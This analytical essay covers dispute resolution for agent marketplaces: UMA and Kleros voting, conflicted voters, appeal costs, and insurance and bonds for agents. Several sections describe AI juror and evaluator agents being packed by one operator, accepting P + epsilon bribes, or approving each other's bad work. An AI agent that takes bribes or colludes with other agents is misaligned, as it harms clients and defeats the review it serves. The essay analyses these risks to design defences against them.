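The perfect match between votes and bets is weaker evidence that the bets influenced the votes than it looks, because a trader who sincerely believes the answer is "No" will both buy "No" shares and vote "No". Studying voters who bet against the expected majority would be more revealing. If they still voted with their bets and accepted the penalty, while similar voters without bets did not vote that way, the money was probably affecting their votes.

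Polymarket replied that UMA's penalties create "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome", whatever bets a voter holds. But a penalty of 0.1% of the stake is too small to deter a voter with a large enough bet. If a voter risks a $10 penalty and holds shares that would pay $1,000, a false vote is worth casting if it has more than a 1% chance of changing the result. Polymarket also said that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the past year, but those include the markets where an interested judge can do the most harm.

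UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, gave a better answer when he said the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". This is plausible for most disputes. In July 2025, DL News' *Suspicious Polymarket activity triggers furore* reported that the winning side had at least 95% of the vote in 26 of the last 30 disputed markets. At the usual turnout, 95% of the vote is 87% of the stake. Removing the interested voters would change such a result only if they held more than 22% of the stake.

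Subtracting the tokens of voters with a stake doesn't remove their influence on everyone else. Devor describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. On the evening of 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on the chat service Discord, and the implied chance of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled on "No". Someone whose announcements can move a price this far could buy shares beforehand, sell them before the ruling, and profit even if the vote went the other way. Devor doesn't allege that this voter did so.

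In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, Hochgürtel (2026) uses the term "phony focal point" for a shared expectation that pulls voters towards a wrong answer. Hochgürtel argues that rulings by UMA or Kleros aren't arbitral awards, because their voters predict what the majority will choose instead of weighing reasons. If courts agree, such a ruling would control only the $500 in escrow, and a client who won could not enforce it under the New York Convention, the treaty that makes arbitral awards enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions.

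Bettors also lobby voters. In chat logs seen by DL News, a token holder said prominent Polymarket bettors often asked for votes that suited their bets. Lambur said his team was not aware of anyone approaching voters directly. Anonymous sources accused two traders of coordinating such campaigns, but both denied it. One of them admitted proposing "Yes" in the Ukraine minerals market, and a pseudonymous investigator found that the proposing wallet had bet $200,000 on that answer. The trader said the US Treasury secretary had announced a deal on television.

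Some voters openly defend voting on questions they have bet on. UMA.rocks, a group to which holders could delegate their votes, removed a member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting while holding positions, and told the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, because UMA pays an ordinary voter about enough for six minutes' reading, while a trader with a large bet may have studied the question for days. But the trader can share that knowledge by arguing the case to the voters, without casting a vote.

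### How few wallets decide

The Journal found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. Outlook Money reports that Bloomberg's analysis of three years of Polymarket disputes attributed about half of all votes to nine wallets. At 92% turnout, half of the votes is 46% of the stake. A group that size couldn't force an answer, but it could block any answer it opposed.

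Treating each wallet as one person can understate or overstate how concentrated voting power is. It understates concentration if one holder splits tokens among many wallets. It can overstate concentration because UMA allows delegation, so a single wallet may cast votes for many owners, who could move their tokens if they disliked its choices.

Proposers are even more concentrated. Nechepurenko measured their shares under the newest Polymarket contract in the data. The last column shows how many equal-sized proposers would give the same concentration.

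| Month in 2025 | Proposals | Addresses | Largest address | Five largest | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 13,707 | 87 | 66.5% | 85.5% | 2.2 |
| October | 14,036 | 67 | 37.3% | 69.4% | 5.8 |
| November | 27,378 | 89 | 45.3% | 70.7% | 4.4 |

Here too, Nechepurenko warns that an address is not an owner. Two of the leading addresses might belong to one company.

One dominant proposer is less dangerous than one dominant voter, because anyone can dispute a false proposal, but the vote can't be disputed. Disputing was also far less concentrated than proposing. In November, 39 addresses raised 64 disputes, and the busiest raised an eighth of them. On questions nobody watches, though, an address that makes two-thirds of the proposals could submit a false answer that suits its own bets. It could also break down and delay thousands of payouts.

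### Approved proposers and managed contracts

UMA's main reform limits who may propose answers. Its managed oracle lets administrators keep lists of approved proposers, set the bond and challenge window for individual questions, and decide who may trigger settlement. Inexperienced users often proposed wrong answers, so limiting proposers should reduce errors and needless disputes. It may also have concentrated proposals among fewer proposers, but Nechepurenko could not test this because the blockchain records don't show who was on the list at each date.

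The reform leaves the vote, and the voters' bets, as they were.

It also moves some of the risk from voters to staff. OpenZeppelin's audit of July 2026 found no critical or high-severity faults, but the auditors assumed that everyone with special powers was honest and left out problems that only a malicious insider could cause. Those powers are considerable, because under the new contracts a market gets its result from the oracle only when an approved "resolver" chooses to settle the question. OpenZeppelin also noted that a custom bond or challenge window stays in force after UMA raises the general minimum. UMA's developers chose to correct such cases by hand.

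Corrupting this part of the system means bribing or hacking the right employee, and the cost of that can't be estimated from a token price. But an employee has a name and an employer, and can be sued or prosecuted, which may be a stronger deterrent than a 0.1% penalty on an anonymous wallet.

Changes to the vote itself have been slower. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. A trader quoted by Outlook Money said earlier promises had led to nothing. Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that by July a lawsuit alleged the process was open to manipulation. The process was still in use in early December, when a market about wallets attributed to bitcoin's inventor was in final review after two challenges (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets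 Into Final Review*, 2026).

Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA. *When prediction markets fail*, published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto, proposes AI judges instead. It argues that voting on one's own bets undermines trust even when the voter is fair. That is right, and the argument also supports a simpler rule, banning votes by anyone with a position. UMA would struggle to enforce this because a voter can bet from a second wallet. A marketplace for agents could enforce it better if it required every juror's operator to prove its legal identity.

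### One operator with many juror agents

A jury of AI agents is easier to pack than a human one, because one operator can run a thousand jurors from a single computer instead of recruiting people. If the court gives every registered agent an equal chance of a seat, the operator can take it over by registering more agents. Drawing jurors in proportion to the money they stake limits the operator's share of seats, on average, to its share of the total stake.

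Even a minority share wins some cases. Suppose one operator controls 30% of the stake and everyone else votes honestly.

| Jurors on the panel | Chance that the operator has a majority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 7 | 13% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 31 | 1% |

If the operator also sells agent work, it can use these seats to approve its own bad files. In a court with $100,000 staked, a 30% share costs $30,000. If the operator wins 22% of disputes over $500 jobs, it gains an average of $110 per dispute. Ignoring fees and penalties, it would earn back the $30,000 after about 270 disputes and still own the stake. Larger panels make this much harder, but they cost more, and they would help the operator if it held more than half of the stake.

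The P + epsilon bribe may also work better on agents than on people. Its weak point is that it assumes jurors care only about pay, but this fairly describes a program whose operator has told it to maximise earnings. Such an agent could find the bribery contract, check that the money is there and change its vote within seconds. The jurors' best reply is for four to reject and three to approve, but copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so they would need some way to assign the roles. A court can refuse jurors that accept outside payments, but it would have to inspect how jurors run to identify them.

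### Checkers who belong to the provider

An optimistic system fails quietly if the provider also owns the checker, which then approves everything.

Assigning checkers at random limits the damage. In the earlier example, providers stopped shirking once they expected more than 20% of jobs to get a real check. If a tenth of the checkers are friendly to the provider, the platform has to send more than 22% of jobs for checking to reach that level. If half are friendly, it has to send more than 40%, which costs about $8 per job at $20 a check. This works only if the provider can't influence the selection, so an escrow that relies on an ERC-8004 validator should itself pick the validator at random.

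A provider might also arrange for a friend to challenge its work and lose on purpose. The friend posts a bond and makes a weak objection, and the provider then cites the ruling in its favour. If each side posts a $500 bond and the winner gets half of the loser's, the pair would lose $250 to protect a $500 payment. The marketplace can stop this from working by letting the client add evidence to any challenge and by keeping the challenge window open for other challengers.

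Planted errors can catch both lazy checkers and biased ones. If a checker finds most of the planted errors in other providers' files but misses them in one provider's files, the checker and that provider are probably connected.

### Traded favours

Separate owners can also collude if they often evaluate each other's work. For example, two companies that both sell agent work and serve as evaluators could approve each other's bad files. If a wrong approval is worth $500 to the company that receives it and costs the evaluator a $20 penalty, granting one pays whenever the chance of getting a favour in return is better than 4%. Neither company has to propose the deal, because one can approve a borderline file and wait to see whether the other returns the favour.

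Rotating evaluators at random makes a returned favour less likely. With 100 evaluators of equal size, a company that received a favour has only a 1% chance of judging the other company's next disputed job. If the other company has dozens of disputed jobs a month, though, it will probably still get a favour back before long. Hiding the provider's name helps more, as long as the file doesn't reveal who made it.

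A marketplace can use statistics to find evaluators and providers who continue to collude. If an evaluator approves 70% of jobs in general but has approved all 20 from one provider, the probability of that happening by luck is less than one in a thousand. But the provider may simply be good, and a marketplace that compares 10,000 pairs should expect about eight such records even if all the companies are honest. It should therefore have someone else review a sample of those jobs before accusing anyone.

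## What appeals cost in money, time and locked capital

Having a second person review a suspicious job costs money, and so does every appeal. For the $500 supplier job, another opinion can cost from less than a cent to about 25 times the price of the job.

### What each kind of ruling costs

The table assumes that a juror earns $25 and that a human arbitrator works for ten hours.

| Ruling | Fee | Time | Capital the challenger locks | If the challenger loses |
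|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | About half a cent, plus network fees | Minutes | None | It loses the fee |
| UMA vote | $500 | 3 to 4 days | $750 | It loses the bond, and the winner gets $250 of it |
| Kleros panel of three | $75 | Up to 12 days | $75 | It pays the jurors |
| Kleros appeal to seven jurors | $175 | Up to 12 days more | $525 | It loses the deposit |
| Human arbitration | About $12,800 | Months | Its share of the fees | It usually pays most of the costs |

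Kota's half-cent figure is for a bot that answers market questions by searching the web. A judge that opens the supplier file and looks up addresses would cost more.

UMA charges about $250 for each vote, according to its *Approved Collateral Types*. On the usual $750 bond, that leaves $500 of the loser's money, and the winner gets half of that, or $250, under the rule in UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*. Polymarket tells users that the winner gets half the whole bond, which would be $375, but the NASCAR disputes paid $250 each. UMA keeps a share so that a dishonest proposer who gets caught can't recover the whole bond by disputing its own answer before anyone else does.

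A juror fee of $25 is realistic. About four years ago, Kleros' token holders approved *KIP-48 Development Courts on xDai*, a proposal for courts to handle freelance software work. It set the fee at 30 xDai, or about $30. The parties have 3.3 days to submit evidence, the jurors have 5.1 days to vote, and the loser has 3.4 days to appeal.

The table's figures for human arbitration are the 2026 fees of the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre, as reported by DLA Piper (2026). Registration costs about $1,280, administration starts at about $1,920, and an arbitrator can charge up to about $960 an hour. A specialist court can cost more. The Netherlands Commercial Court charges each party €19,518, or €26,024 on appeal, whatever the sum in dispute, according to NCC's *Costs*. In a presentation to the UN's trade law commission, Ast, a founder of Kleros, asked who would go to court or international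 arbitration over $500 against an anonymous party.

### The price of a full set of appeals

Each appeal in Kleros or Accord roughly doubles the jury, so the last jury costs more than all the earlier ones combined. The deposits and times below follow Kleros' rules.

| Panel | Jurors' fees | Fees so far | Deposit from the side that lost | Deposit from the side that won | Days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
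| 3 jurors | $75 | $75 | | | 12 |
| 7 jurors | $175 | $250 | $525 | $350 | 23 |
| 15 jurors | $375 | $625 | $1,125 | $750 | 35 |
| 31 jurors | $775 | $1,400 | $2,325 | $1,550 | 47 |

The four panels have 56 seats, so at $25 a seat the fees come to $1,400, nearly three times the price of the job. At Schuh's example fee of $5 a seat, the total would be $280, but $5 pays for only 15 minutes of a juror's time at $20 an hour. Aragon Court's panels grew faster, to 9, 27 and then 81 jurors (Aragon's *Appeals*), so three appeals would cost $2,925 at the same $25 a seat.

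### How outsiders fund appeals

The deposits are larger than the fees because they also pay whoever backed the right side. George, in *Parameterization for Kleros courts*, says the side that lost usually deposits two to three times the next panel's fees, and the side that won deposits 1.5 to two times. The table uses the higher figures.

Suppose the provider wins before three jurors and the client appeals. The client's side deposits $525 and the provider's side $350. The jurors take $175, and the winning side gets the remaining $700. An outsider who put up the provider's $350 would gain or lose $350, and would profit on average if the provider had a better than even chance of winning. An outsider who backed the client would risk $525 to gain $175, and would need the client to have a 75% chance of winning just to break even.

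In most Kleros applications, if only one side funds its deposit, that side wins. A provider that won the first ruling but can't raise $350 would therefore lose the $500. Kleros lets anyone contribute part of either deposit, so that a rich party can't win just by appealing until its opponent runs out of money. Outsiders have good reason to contribute when the case is clear and public, but they can't assess a private supplier file. Nethermind's page on Kleros suggests that contracts also offer insurance against appeal fees, which a party would buy before the first ruling.

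In Accord, the appellant pays for the new jurors, posts an equal bond and adds one juror fee to a bounty. For a panel of seven, that is $175 + $175 + $25, or $375. The other side doesn't have to match this deposit. If the first appeal succeeds, the appellant gets the bond back and receives a $50 bounty, for a net cost of $150. If it fails, the appellant loses the $175 in fees and probably the $25 too. The escrow program could make the other party reimburse a successful appellant, but Schuh leaves that to the program's developer.

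### When a dispute is worth raising

A dispute is worth raising if the money a party can expect to win exceeds its expected fees, the cost of locked capital and the cost of delay. Let V be the sum at stake and p the chance of winning. Let W be what the dispute costs a winner, which is negative if the winner collects part of the loser's bond, and L what it costs a loser. If the party locks up K for t years, and could otherwise earn a return of r a year, the condition is:

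p(V − W) > (1 − p)L + rt(K + pV)

The cost of locked capital is usually small. Even at 20% a year, locking up $750 for four days costs $1.64. A bigger problem for many agents is that they don't have $750 to lock up.

The next table shows the smallest sum worth disputing at that rate of return if a thorough AI judge costs $1, arbitration takes six months, and the loser pays the arbitrator.

| Ruling | 80% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning |
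|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $1.25 | $2 |
| Kleros panel of three | $20 | $76 |
| UMA vote, minimum bond of $250 | $63 | $252 |
| UMA vote, $750 bond | Any sum | $504 |
| Accord appeal to seven jurors | $202 | $352 |
| Kleros appeal to seven jurors | Any sum | $359 |
| Human arbitration | $4,450 | $15,700 |

"Any sum" means that a party confident of winning would profit from the other side's bond even if nothing else were at stake. But a UMA vote on a $20 job would cost the two parties $500 together, so they would do better to split the $20.

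Large bonds also deter honest providers. If a provider makes a 20% profit on each job but loses a claim on one job in a hundred, forfeiting a $750 bond each time, it loses money on average on jobs priced below about $40.

On the $500 job, every ruling in the table except human arbitration is worth seeking in a dispute about the supplier addresses if the evidence is strong. The odds of winning are closer to even on whether the summary is "usable", so a client should be cautious about posting $750 to dispute it. These thresholds exclude the party's own time. For a party with an 80% chance of winning, an hour spent preparing evidence, valued at $20, raises the threshold for a Kleros panel from $20 to about $45.

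### Why appeals get more expensive

Rising fees discourage weak appeals and make bribery expensive. To control every panel up to 31 jurors, a briber has to buy 30 seats (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). Schuh calculates that the briber must pay each juror at least the fee plus the penalty. With a $25 fee and a $100 penalty, bribing all 30 costs at least $3,750.

The briber has to pay for later panels only if the victim keeps appealing. Buying two of the first three jurors costs $250, so bribery is profitable on a $500 job if the victim gives up. One appeal raises the total to $750, which makes bribery unprofitable. An Accord victim with an 80% chance of winning should make that appeal, but the third appeal is worthwhile only if about $900 or more is at stake. Small jobs are therefore protected by the first one or two appeals.

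Schuh acknowledges that a briber can also pay the victim not to appeal. If the first appeal has an 80% chance of success, it is worth about $240 to the victim of a $500 fraud. The briber could pay the jurors $250 and the victim $240, and keep $10 of the $500.

The P + epsilon bribe, which costs the attacker nothing if it works, requires a different defence. George estimates that an attacker offering it in every round of Kleros' General Court would need about 110 million PNK in reserve, roughly a seventh of all the tokens. The attacker could instead appeal every ruling and offer the bribe only in the last round, whose ruling nobody can appeal. Removing the limit on appeals would prevent this, but a rich party could then delay payment indefinitely by appealing again and again, with each round adding 14.5 days.

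### Nuisance disputes

A nuisance dispute makes sense for an attacker if it costs the victim much more than it costs the attacker, or if the victim will pay to end it. Under UMA's rules, a client that falsely disputes a $500 job and loses the vote forfeits $750. The provider collects $250 but waits up to four days for its pay and bond, a delay that costs it about $3. The client gains only if the delay itself is useful, for example because an ERC-8183 escrow expires.

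Low fees make false complaints more attractive. In Schuh's example, a client pays $15 to open a dispute over a $2,000 job. If the client risks nothing else, false complaints are profitable on average when the jury believes more than 0.75% of them. A client who loses should therefore also owe the provider something.

AI judges make false complaints a bigger problem because they are cheap to use. Filing 1,000 false complaints at half a cent each costs $5. If someone at the provider's company spends five minutes answering each one, at $20 an hour, the provider loses about $1,670. A $2 deposit, paid to the provider when a complaint fails, would cover the cost of that time. It would also make false complaints about $5 jobs unprofitable, even if the AI judge were wrong 10% of the time.

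### Whether appeals improve accuracy

George published juror votes from Kleros' Blockchain Non-Technical Court, which mostly decided whether tokens belonged on a curated list. In first rounds, 91.7% of votes matched the last jury's ruling, compared with 77.9% in second rounds. Only contested cases reach the larger second-round juries, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean those juries are worse. The first-round figure is also inflated, because most cases ended in that round and the majority's votes were compared with its own ruling.

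If each second panel had seven jurors, the 280 second-round votes suggest that about 40 of the court's 356 cases went to a second panel. They don't show how many rulings changed. When a three-juror panel is overturned, at least two of its votes count as losing votes, so the 81 losing votes in first rounds could reflect anywhere from zero to 40 reversals.

Even a count of reversals wouldn't settle the question. A US federal judge may correctly apply a precedent that a higher court then overturns (Above the Law, 2021).

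In theory, much of the benefit of appeals comes from who chooses to appeal. If each juror is independently right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time and a panel of seven 87%.

| Who appeals once | Right in the end | Average cost of the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78% | $0 |
| Every loser | 87% | $175 |
| Only losers who were right | 97% | $38 |

A deposit helps if parties who know they are wrong are less willing to risk losing it. It works better in disputes about the supplier addresses, where the provider probably knows whether it checked them, than in disputes about the summary, where both sides may believe they are right.

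The calculation also assumes that the second panel decides independently. *KIP-87*, a proposal on Kleros' forum, argues that jurors copy votes they can see and that appeal panels tend to follow the earlier ruling. Kleros' *May 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern in disputes from 2025 and presents the proposed hidden-vote court as a way to test whether outcomes change. If later panels copy earlier ones, the $175 buys little independent review.

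An appeal to a newer AI model may reverse a ruling because the two models disagree about the burden of proof. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes this happening in a fraud complaint against the fintech company Lemon. An older version of Claude ruled for the customer. A newer version agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the case. The parties could have settled the burden of proof in the contract.

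### Jobs too small for a ruling

A $75 jury is too expensive for a $5 job, and even a five-minute check by a person costs a third of the job's price. One alternative is to audit a few jobs at random and impose a large penalty for each bad one. As with random checks on the supplier job, the expected loss from forfeited pay and the penalty must at least equal what cheating saves. Suppose skipping the work on a $5 job saves $2 and an audit costs $20.

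| Share of jobs audited | Penalty needed | Audit cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15 | $2.00 |
| 2% | $95 | $0.40 |
| 0.5% | $395 | $0.10 |

Honest providers also fail audits sometimes. If they fail 5% of their audits, they lose an average of 10 cents per job in every row, but the rare $395 penalty could bankrupt a small provider. The deposit also has to grow with the number of open jobs. At a 2% audit rate, a provider that cheats on 1,000 jobs at once saves $2,000 and should expect about 20 penalties, so a single $95 deposit wouldn't deter it. The provider would need to lock up about $1,900.

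Batching spreads the cost of one ruling over many jobs. If a client combines 100 similar $5 jobs into one dispute, a $75 panel costs 75 cents per job. The jurors could inspect ten jobs chosen at random and refund a share of the $500 equal to the share of inspected jobs they find bad. If 30% of all the jobs are bad, the refund will average $150 but will typically be about $70 too high or too low. Inspecting 25 jobs reduces the typical error to about $45. Kleros added tools for handling disputes in batches in May 2025. Batching works best when one client has many orders with the same provider, because different clients may have different complaints.

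Relying on reputation costs even less. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), *ERC-8004* uses client feedback for low-stakes tasks and reserves staked re-runs and proofs for high-stakes ones. Suppose a provider makes $1 on each honest job and its client notices half of all failures. Cheating to save $2 loses money on average if getting caught would cost the provider more than four future jobs. But the threat of losing those jobs doesn't deter a provider that can open a new account for free. Hu and Chen add in *Insured Agents* (2025) that an agent's record becomes a poor guide when its operator changes the model, prompt or tools.

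Insurance can pay the client without establishing who was at fault. If 2% of $5 jobs fail, payouts average 10 cents per job. An insurer can't afford to spend $20 investigating a $5 claim, so it would have to pay small claims without checking them. If a tenth of the clients who received good work also claimed, the average payout would rise to about 59 cents per job. Limiting each client's claims would lower that average, though a client with many accounts could get around the limit.

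### Insurance and bonds for agents

Ordinary business insurance may not help. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers have mostly not priced the risk from agents and increasingly exclude it. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* names AIG and W.R. Berkley among the insurers moving to exclude AI liabilities.

Hu and Chen propose using AI agents as insurers. The provider pays a premium, and the insurer posts a stake on its behalf. In return, the insurer can inspect the provider's private logs, so the logs don't have to be shown to strangers in a dispute. A client files a claim and posts a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the client can escalate by posting a larger bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier decides.

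The paper proves that honest behaviour is an equilibrium under three conditions. The insurer's stake must cover the client's loss. The provider's deposit plus the value of its future business must exceed what it gains by cheating. The third condition, 2L + B > F, is meant to ensure that a wronged client will escalate, where L is the client's loss, B is the escalation bond and F is the verifier's fee.

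The third condition counts the client's loss twice. A client who wins recovers its loss L and gains the bond B, so if it also pays the verifier's fee F, escalating is worthwhile only when L + B > F. With a $100 loss, a $50 bond and a $200 fee, Hu and Chen's condition holds, but the client would spend $200 to receive $150. Elsewhere, their rules make the loser pay the fee, which would avoid this problem. The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Hu and Chen ran no experiment, and they leave open how insurers should price failures that hit many agents at once because the agents share a model.

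The Agentic Risk Standard also uses underwriters. Its developers include researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions* reports that in the developers' 5,000 simulated episodes, underwriting reduced users' losses by 24% to 61%, depending on prices and how the underwriters estimated risk.

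Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a bond for the narrower purpose of compensating people when an agent damages a database or other system. Before the agent acts, a contract sets what it may touch, how to repair damage, the maximum payout and the evidence required. If the agent causes damage, the system first tries the repair and then pays for any remaining damage. Claims with signed records go through UMA's oracle, and disputed or incomplete ones go to an arbitrator such as Kleros.

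In simulations of database work with deliberately introduced faults, the system reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% compared with controlling permissions and repairing damage locally. An ordinary central escrow with the same payout rule did exactly as well. The blockchain's advantage is that no single company can withhold the payout. In one detailed run, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of that fall, and executing fewer harmful actions accounted for the other 1,332.

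The system depends on somebody challenging inflated claims. Losses rose about fivefold when nobody did, and the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims when challengers colluded. A bond of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16. This limit matters to any insurer whose agents all run on the same model, since they could fail together.

Network fees can also make small claims cost more than they are worth. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, at one assumed transaction price on the Base network, a claim would cost $278 if undisputed and $309 if disputed. At the much lower price they measured on the test network, an undisputed claim would cost about six cents.
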